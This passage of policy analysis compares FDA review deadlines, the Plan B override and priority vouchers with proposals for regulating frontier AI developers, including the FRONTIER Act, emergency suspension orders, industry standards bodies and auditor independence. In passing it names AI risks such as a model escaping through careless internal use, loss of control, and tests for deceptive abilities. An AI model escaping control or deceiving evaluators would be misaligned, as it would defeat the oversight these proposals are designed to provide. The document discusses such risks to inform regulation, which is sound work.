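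If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, and the agency can meet the deadline by refusing approval. The deadlines put pressure on the FDA through its budget. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that no law required the agency to meet them, but Congress tied the periodic renewal of the fees drug companies pay to the agency's performance. In 2008 those fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

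Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The target dates were not the only cause, because the fees also paid for more staff. The arrangement carries some risk of regulatory capture, because the industry negotiates the targets with the FDA before each renewal. However, a company cannot secure an approval by paying the fee, which it owes whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

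### Approvals just before the deadline

FDA reviewers tended to approve drugs close to their review deadlines. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs under the six-month target, that chance was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and about 12 times higher than in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. When the target for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it.

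In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with those it approved at other times, to see whether the rush affected safety. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

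| | Original study | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1993–2004 | 1993–2005 |
| Drugs approved just before the deadline | 97 | 88 |
| Share with severe safety problems | 14% | 15% |
| Drugs approved at other times | 216 | 226 |
| Share with severe safety problems | 3% | 5% |

The correction reduced the gap from more than fourfold to threefold. The gap represents a small number of drugs. If the lower rate had applied to the 88 near-deadline drugs, about nine fewer would have needed a warning or withdrawal.

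The FDA also disputed the timing of approvals. Its deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's count of 88 out of 314. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. A colleague had authorised managers to miss deadlines when necessary, but only in 2008, after the approvals in the study.

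In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved near the deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times higher and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times higher. The second figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and its published margin of error ranges from about 1.5 to 32 times.

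Difficult drugs might explain some of this, because reviewers with doubts tend to use all the time they have. But the comparison group included drugs that ran past the deadline, which presumably raised the hardest questions. Rushed labeling is also a plausible mechanism, since labels tell doctors which patients should avoid a drug. In a 2003 survey by the department's inspector general, FDA staff described rushing to finish labels at the end of a review. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that rushing caused some harm. Deadlines may still have helped patients overall by getting useful drugs to them sooner, as the 2012 paper acknowledges.

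Any regulator with fixed deadlines should expect decisions to cluster just before them, and the effect probably grows with the penalty for lateness. The NRC's new fee caps put similar pressure on its reviewers because the agency can't bill for overruns, and the deadlines in some proposals for reviewing AI models would do the same. A deadline is safer if officials can extend it once for a published reason. The FDA already adds up to three months when a company submits major new data late in a review. Carpenter preferred that Congress rely less on deadlines and pay for many more reviewers. An agency could also record how close to the deadline it made each decision and check whether last-minute decisions were followed by more incidents, which would reveal a problem sooner than waiting 16 years for an outside study.

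### How the health secretary overruled the FDA on Plan B

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within a day of unprotected sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In December 2003 an advisory committee voted 23 to 4 to allow sales without a prescription or age limit, but the agency refused for years. In 2009 federal judge Edward Korman found that the Bush White House had influenced that refusal through the commissioner's office. He ordered the FDA to reconsider its decision without political pressure, and to let 17-year-olds buy the drug without a prescription in the meantime.

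In February 2011 the manufacturer, Teva, applied to sell a one-pill version, Plan B One-Step, without a prescription to customers of any age. FDA scientists concluded that adolescents could understand the label and use the pill properly. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the FDA to refuse. Hamburg announced the refusal the same day in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (2011), but wrote that she agreed with her scientists and that Sebelius had directed her to overrule them.

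Sebelius, in *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary*, argued that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy the pill. She noted that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11.1, and that young girls think and behave differently from older adolescents. She added that the law makes the secretary responsible for drug regulation, "acting through the FDA Commissioner". President Obama supported her. Her position had some democratic justification, since many voters would consider children's access to contraception more than a scientific question, and she took public responsibility for the decision. Hamburg accepted that Congress had given the secretary the authority, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

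In *Tummino v. Hamburg*, decided on 5 April 2013, Judge Korman called Secretary Sebelius's motive "obviously political" and ordered the FDA to allow sales without age limits. He doubted that she had the power to decide the matter herself, because the statute requires her to act through a commissioner whom only the president can remove. He held that even if she had that power, she had used it arbitrarily.

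He reached that conclusion mostly by comparing her reasons with the FDA's own files:

- Sebelius faulted Teva for lacking data on the youngest girls, but the FDA had told the company that it could drop its quota of 11- to 13-year-olds, since so few of them needed the drug.
- She gave no reason for refusing access to girls aged 13 to 16, whose ability to use the pill she had not questioned.
- The FDA let shops sell a weight-loss drug meant only for adults to anyone, relying on a warning label. Its staff had written that reliance on labels was the agency's normal practice.

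A politician refused Teva's application because it lacked data that the agency had said the company did not have to provide. This would worry any company that agrees on its tests with a regulator in advance.

The written record made the interference easy to see, partly because Hamburg made her scientists' view public. If she had only sent Teva a confidential refusal, outsiders might have assumed that her scientists had doubts. The earlier interference, under Bush, came through the commissioner's office with no such announcement, and documenting it took a congressional audit and years of litigation. With a legal duty to publish the staff's assessment, disclosure would no longer depend on the commissioner. Congress could impose the same duty on an AI agency.

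Even with publication, the remedy was slow. The government dropped its resistance in June 2013, 18 months after Sebelius's order and 12 years after campaigners first petitioned the FDA. Women's health advocates and individual women brought the case and won the wider access. Korman observed in a later memorandum that Teva, the company, had never challenged the refusal in court and had instead agreed with the FDA to sell the pill to those aged 15 and over. A company that needs its regulator's goodwill for its next product has reason to settle, so a law that lets customers and other affected people sue can expose interference that the company would tolerate.

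### Priority vouchers and pricing deals

In June 2025 President Trump's FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a pilot programme called the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The FDA promised a decision on selected products in one to two months, instead of the usual 10 to 12 (Serebrov 2026, *US FDA pondering next steps for CNPV*). By the end of March 2026 the FDA had chosen 18 products from 16 companies.

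According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), a product had to serve one of five national priorities to qualify for a voucher. These included meeting a large unmet medical need, making drugs in the United States and making them more affordable. Winners could submit data in stages and got more contact with reviewers, and a council of senior officials and specialists considered their applications. But a company could not tell from five broad priorities how officials would rank it against other applicants.

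Some awards coincided with pricing agreements. The first group of vouchers, on 16 October 2025, included one for a fertility drug from EMD Serono, which announced a pricing deal with the White House that day. On 6 November, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed with Trump to lower the prices of their obesity drugs, and both received vouchers the same day. Other early winners, such as the small companies Achieve Life Sciences and Disc Medicine, had no such agreement, so a deal was not required. Some overlap was likely anyway, because the government had announced agreements with 26 companies by September 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *A hidden tradeoff in Trump's drug pricing deals*). Same-day announcements are harder to attribute to chance, but affordability was an official criterion, so the administration could reward a price cut without breaking its own rules.

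The FDA said it kept its scientific standards and saved time by organising reviews better. Much of an ordinary review is spent waiting for files to pass between offices, so a team that meets to discuss the whole application may well do the same work sooner. An elected government can also reasonably decide which health needs come first, and patients benefit from cheaper drugs as well as earlier approvals.

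The weakness in this defence is that a price cut is not evidence that a drug is safe or that scientists can check it quickly. If a company can earn a faster review by making an unrelated concession to the White House, its competitors will learn to offer concessions too. Carpenter's findings are also a reason to be cautious about a review deadline several times shorter than any he studied, although the vouchers are too recent for a similar safety comparison.

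Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer drug reviews for two decades, said in January 2026 that political appointees had breached the firewall protecting review decisions (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). He had retired a month earlier, weeks after becoming head of the drug centre. Pazdur knew the reviews well, but his statement does not establish that the FDA approved any particular drug for political reasons.

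### New leaders and an uncertain programme

The officials behind the vouchers did not stay long. Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?* (2026) traces the departures:

| When | Who | Post |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Sara Brenner | Principal deputy commissioner; moved to another health agency |
| End of April | Vinay Prasad | Head of the centre for vaccines and other biological products |
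| May | Marty Makary | Commissioner |
| Mid-May | Tracy Beth Høeg | Acting head of the drug centre |

Brenner, Prasad and Høeg had all sat on the voucher council. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the FDA's food division, became acting commissioner and chairman of the council, though the chairman does not vote on approvals. HHS said the programme's direction would not change, but a member of the commissioner's staff said applications would no longer routinely need a council meeting. At a public hearing in June, companies suggested improvements and several other speakers criticised the whole idea, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*.

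McGovern reports that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by November, but none since Makary left. HHS said the pilot was continuing, despite reports that the agency had shelved it. A company that had chosen an American factory partly in the hope of getting a voucher could not tell whether the program still existed.

Congress has authorised a different voucher, which a company can earn by developing a drug for certain neglected or rare diseases and then use or sell. Mondaq suggests that recent high sale prices for these vouchers show a preference for the statutory programme. The prices are weak evidence because Makary's vouchers cannot be sold, so they have no price to compare. Still, a buyer paying for a faster review would want a promise that does not depend on who the commissioner is.

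The FDA's experience suggests that statutes and written reviews protect a regulator's standard of evidence better than they protect the order in which it reviews applications. New leaders cannot repeal the requirement for well-controlled trials, and if they overrule their scientists on a drug, the file may show it. They have much more freedom to choose which applications go first. A company that waits ten months while a competitor with a voucher waits two has no refusal to challenge, and the scientific review of the competitor's drug does not explain why it went first. The leaders of a respected agency can therefore reward companies with faster reviews while keeping its standard of evidence. A frontier AI developer can lose its lead if its review is delayed by a few months, so the law should set the order of reviews as carefully as the test itself, require reasons for every exception, and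 forbid officials to consider concessions unrelated to the model's safety.

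## Proposals for a federal regulator of frontier AI

No American statute regulates frontier AI as the drug-approval law regulates medicines. The most detailed attempt to write one is Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combines published safety plans, private inspectors and a power to suspend dangerous models. Rival proposals would give the power to suspend models to an industry body or another department, or leave it out.

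### Three tiers of developer

The bill adds duties as a developer grows, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
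| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay fees; report regularly on risks from using its models internally |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

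Under the bill, as in California, a developer would write its own framework and then have to follow it. To prevent companies from complying by following a weak plan, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, after public comment, within 180 days of enactment. Developers would have to publish their frameworks six months later. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

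The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the under secretary from dismissal, but it could still require confirmation, which would let senators question a nominee in public.

The computing threshold is a weak point. Training one model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but the reports, frameworks and emergency powers apply only to models above that threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could bring such models under the law. Raising it could also free a favoured company from its duties,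 though the favour would at least be visible, because the under secretary would first have to seek public comment and the change could take effect only 180 days after publication.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, tests only whether a developer followed its own framework. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary, assesses whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are adequate.

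To get a licence, an applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, the IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was enough. The public would get a redacted version.

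An IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion but could cause a $500 billion disaster. If the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 2%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would choose which one to hire. According to Capitol Releases, AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted its auditing provisions clarified.

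A developer could face fines for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill sets no clear penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary does not have to act on the referral or explain a decision not to, so a favoured developer might escape an order. Requiring the secretary to answer every referral in writing would be a simple improvement.

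The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This exception rewards IVOs for candour. But an official who disliked a developer could pressure that developer's IVO, whose business would depend on the licence. Expert panels would advise on revocations, though the under secretary could overrule them.

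### Emergency orders under Section 8

Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement.

The bill's definition of a catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill defines an "imminent" risk only as one that is "present or impending". Since a risk is only a possibility, a secretary could argue that any model capable of causing a catastrophe presents that risk now. A better definition would specify how likely and how soon the harm must be.

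The secretary normally starts with a provisional order and can replace it with a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding that gives the facts and main reasons |
| Developer's chance to respond | Notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time | A hearing on the provisional order, if the developer requests one within 10 days |
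| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Publication | Congress gets a copy within three days; the public need not | Published with redactions; Congress gets a copy within three days |
| Court review | None until a final order, except for constitutional challenges to the law itself | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |

At the hearing, the developer can see everything the secretary relied on, and the secretary must justify the order. But the secretary also decides the outcome, within 30 days of the request. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger passes. A developer can ask for an order to be lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years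 in prison.

Two clauses give the secretary more freedom than they appear to. A finding needs a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, which gives the secretary a reason not to publish any. The secretary can also renew a final order any number of times, though each renewal requires new evidence and a court can review each renewal.

The most important limit is that the new power in Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken mainly for that reason, even one taken under existing powers.

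### June 2026 under the new rules

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would still have made the decision on 12 June. He could have issued a provisional order that evening, and Anthropic could have lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just as quickly.

But he would have had to claim a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is a demanding standard for the bypass that Amazon reported. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could produce the same exploit, and the bill is unclear about whether that would count. One clause covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. Another excludes information available elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model, which favours the government.

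Anthropic would also have known from the order what it had to do. Lutnick would have had to choose among the conflicting demands that officials made in June and put his conditions in writing. Once Anthropic met those conditions, he could not have insisted on unrelated concessions, such as computing power for government tests.

The timetable would have changed little. If Anthropic had applied on 13 June to have the order lifted, Lutnick would have had until 27 June to answer, three days before he actually removed the controls. A hearing requested the same day could have lasted until 13 July.

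Access to the courts might have been worse under the bill. No court can review a provisional order for the first 45 days, and the June controls lasted only 18. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the courts might never review it. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to Section 8 or the secretary's authority, but probably not a claim that a particular order was retaliation for a company's speech. A court might still hear that claim, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims from the courts. Customers would have no right to a hearing, and the bill would have barred Legion LegalTech's suit against the shutdown for as long as the order was provisional. A short court hearing within the first week, open to affected customers, would fill most of this gap.

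Lutnick might also have avoided Section 8. His letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and he could have insisted that this was different from an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would then have had to decide which was his actual reason. If Anthropic had trained the models with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither the emergency power nor the limit on other powers would have applied.

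OpenAI would probably still have restricted the release of GPT-5.6 that month in the same way. The limit on other powers covers any official "action" that restricts a model, which might include a phone call, but it helps only companies that are willing to sue.

### Mandatory testing, with and without a veto

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, CAISI would have to test every frontier model by a deadline but could not block a release. Officials could still single out a company by testing its model more harshly or publishing unflattering results. This design protects well against a political veto but does little to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

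The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its duties on testing and liability depend on the term. Two of the dangers it covers, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves, have no agreed measure. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it tests. The institute adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

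Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse a model's release if it failed tests. Two days later, Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's models offline without any published test. Under Anthropic's proposal, whoever declares a failure could single out a company unless the tests and passing scores were fixed in advance.

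OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules and "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". This is closer to Anthropic's position, because a safety bar for stopping development has little effect unless someone can enforce it.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

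Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbroking firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's oversight. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join. FINRA inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules, and a punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

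This arrangement appeals to people worried about political pressure because the president cannot dismiss FINRA's board. But that independence also makes it constitutionally vulnerable, as the brokerage Alpine Securities showed. FINRA wanted to expel Alpine for allegedly violating an earlier order, using a fast-track procedure in which expulsion would take effect before the SEC reviewed it. The firm would probably be out of business by the time of that review.

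In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Congress may let a private body help an agency enforce the law, but the agency must keep the final say, which it does not have if the firm has already closed by the time of its review. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review but let the rest of the proceeding continue. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA was probably using executive power without answering to the president. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

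A months-long ban on a frontier model could do similar damage, since competitors would overtake it in the meantime. To be safe under *Alpine*, an AI body would need the SEC's approval before a ban took effect. But the final decision would then rest with the SEC's commissioners, whom the president can probably dismiss after *Slaughter*. The body's independence would still help, because the SEC could overrule the body only by openly rejecting its experts' findings.

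The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act are on firmer ground. They report on developers but cannot punish them, and the secretary issues any order.

A member of an AI body could also have more influence over a competitor's case than a member of FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. An AI body might have six, each with a great deal to gain from delaying another's model. Nguyen and colleagues are worried about industry money as well. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which undermined trust in the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues would have neutral donors fund the safety standards, limit industry money to shared testing equipment, and have public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

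### From opt-in certification to a new agency

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a lighter system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to be certified. Those that met a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Officials could not order a certified model off the market, but an unfriendly official could remove the developer's legal protection by revoking the certifier's licence.

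Ball's system gives developers a reason to take part without forcing them to. But people injured by someone's misuse of a model could no longer sue its developer. Certifiers would also compete for customers and might do so by being lenient.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for much closer oversight. Like bank examiners, supervisors would have broad access to a company's internal information and considerable discretion over how to respond. This suits a technology whose dangers may appear during training or internal use, long before officials would have a release to test. It also suits companies that change their models every few weeks.

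Continuous supervision is probably the hardest of these designs to protect from political pressure, because much of it happens in private conversations that leave no order to appeal. Payday lenders alleged that federal bank supervisors in the 2010s had quietly pressed banks to drop them as customers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation settled with them in 2019 and acknowledged that some employees had acted contrary to its policies. An AI supervisor should therefore have to record every request in writing, and companies should be free to show those records to an inspector general or a court.

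Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. That condition is easier to check than a prediction of danger and harder to use as a pretext, but officials could act only after the damage had begun. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer might have to answer to two secretaries.

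Other lawmakers want a new agency. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency. A specialist agency could build expertise that the Commerce Department lacks and, unlike the Commerce Department, would not also have to promote American exports. But independent status now gives an agency less protection from political pressure than it once did, and a cabinet department would be even closer to the president. If a pause lasted until the agency existed, anyone who could delay its appointments could also prolong the pause.

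| Design | Who could single out a company | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, or the under secretary through an IVO's licence | Time limits, a hearing, and a court once an order is final |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's testers | They cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's proposal | The officials who judge a model's test results | Tests and passing scores fixed in advance |
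| Hassabis's industry body | Its board, including competitors | The supervising agency, then a court |
| Ball's certification | A certifier, or the officials who license it | The developer can change certifiers or opt out |
| Wills's supervision | Individual supervisors and their superiors | Written records and appeals, if the law requires them |
| Lieu's shutdown power | The homeland security secretary | An incident must have happened |
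| New agency | Its head, under pressure from the president | Written criteria and the courts |

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these designs apply to particular models. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should instead apply to companies, selected by a test such as how much they spend on AI research and development.

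One of their reasons is that computing thresholds are weak, as Kaplan's figures illustrate. Developers now also improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer when they answer. Another reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not cover weak security that could let a thief copy the model before release, or careless internal use that could let it escape.

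Spending is also easier to predict than a model's abilities. A company knows its budget a year ahead, so it can tell when it will become subject to the law and prepare. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending for its upper tiers, but a company enters them only after training a model above the computing threshold. Congress could remove that condition for very large developers and apply their duties to every general-purpose model they build.

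Legislators could set thresholds to target particular companies, because they can see exactly which ones each threshold would cover. With only about half a dozen leading developers, a small change to a spending threshold could subject one company to regulation and exempt its closest competitor. The Constitution offers little protection against this. It forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by statute, but the D.C. Circuit upheld a 1996 telecommunications law that named the regional Bell telephone companies, because the restrictions were not a punishment. The court also upheld the 2024 law that named TikTok.

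A threshold set well below what any current leader spends would reduce this danger, because no company could easily fall just outside it. The law could also index the figure to inflation, so officials would not need to revisit it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents think the developers asking for regulation are the ones who would benefit from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He has made similar charges against OpenAI and METR. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has spoken of "moat digging", where a moat is anything that keeps competitors out.

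The economic argument behind this is sound. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. Incumbents may therefore welcome a costly rule if it burdens their challengers more. They also have more staff to help write the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth at the point where a startup tries to become a frontier developer.

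Amodei replied in 2025 that the California law his company supported exempted smaller companies from its main duties. The FRONTIER Act goes further. Its most expensive requirement, the IVO, applies only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion in three years. If minor rules would ruin a company, it could not build a leading model anyway. This answers the objection about cost, but not the worry that a few large companies would shape the tests.

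METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which weakens the claim that it promotes evaluation to make money, though some developers have given it free access and computing credits. A law requiring outside evaluation would still increase METR's influence, so officials should open IVO licensing to applicants who disagree with its methods.

Governing informally does not prevent capture either. Any company can read a statute and comment on a proposed rule, but a private understanding with the White House favors companies that can get a meeting. A startup is unlikely to match the access of the six executives who signed the September accord. Sacks's objection therefore supports setting high thresholds and keeping industry out of the final decisions, but it is a weak reason to prefer unwritten arrangements.

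How auditors are chosen under the FRONTIER Act matters more than which company supports the bill. A developer would both choose and pay its auditor and its IVO. The bill bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the findings, and the under secretary would write further rules on conflicts of interest. Even with these rules, an auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

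An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on a trial in which auditors were instead assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

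Congress could use the same method for IVOs. Very large developers would pay into a common fund, and a random draw would assign each of them a qualified IVO. The draw should be public, because an official who could choose the inspector might pick a hostile one for a company out of favour. The scheme would need at least three or four IVOs with enough expertise, and the audit office's yearly report on the IVO market, which the bill provides for, would show whether that many exist.

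Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia and his colleagues are also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure.

### Prospects in the new Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped the bill would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The House had not voted on it by early December.

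The November elections improved the chances that Congress will pass some kind of AI bill. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

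A veto is a real possibility. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has been working on improvements that need no new legal powers, and Section 8 would take away some of the powers his administration used in June. Democrats have a new reason to want those limits while a Republican is president, and some Republicans may come to want them too if they expect to lose the White House in 2028.

Besides letting stricter state laws survive, Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text, so developers could not yet check the wording of any emergency power. If Obernolte does not support the new version, Trahan will lose the Republican author who made the original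 bill bipartisan.

Rivalry between committees may slow legislation further. Some incoming Democratic chairs oppose a special committee on AI because it would take work away from them. None of the three speakers at the panel discussion Keith covered expected a comprehensive law within a year.

Congress has just shown, however, that it can pass the kind of protection developers want. On 1 December the House approved a permitting bill for energy and other projects, which the Senate had passed 63 to 32, and sent it to Trump. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes two of the bill's provisions as the most controversial. One limits the government's power to revoke permits that an earlier administration granted, and the other lets applicants sue if they believe discriminatory policies are delaying or disadvantaging their applications.

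Trump strongly supported that bill even though it limits what his own officials can do, presumably because it also speeds up projects he wants. An AI bill could offer a similar exchange, with faster and more certain approvals for developers in return for limits on the officials who grant them. It could also copy the right to sue, so that a developer could challenge an official who restricted its model but not a competitor's equally capable one. To win, the developer would need to see how officials had treated the competitor, so officials would have to publish their decisions.
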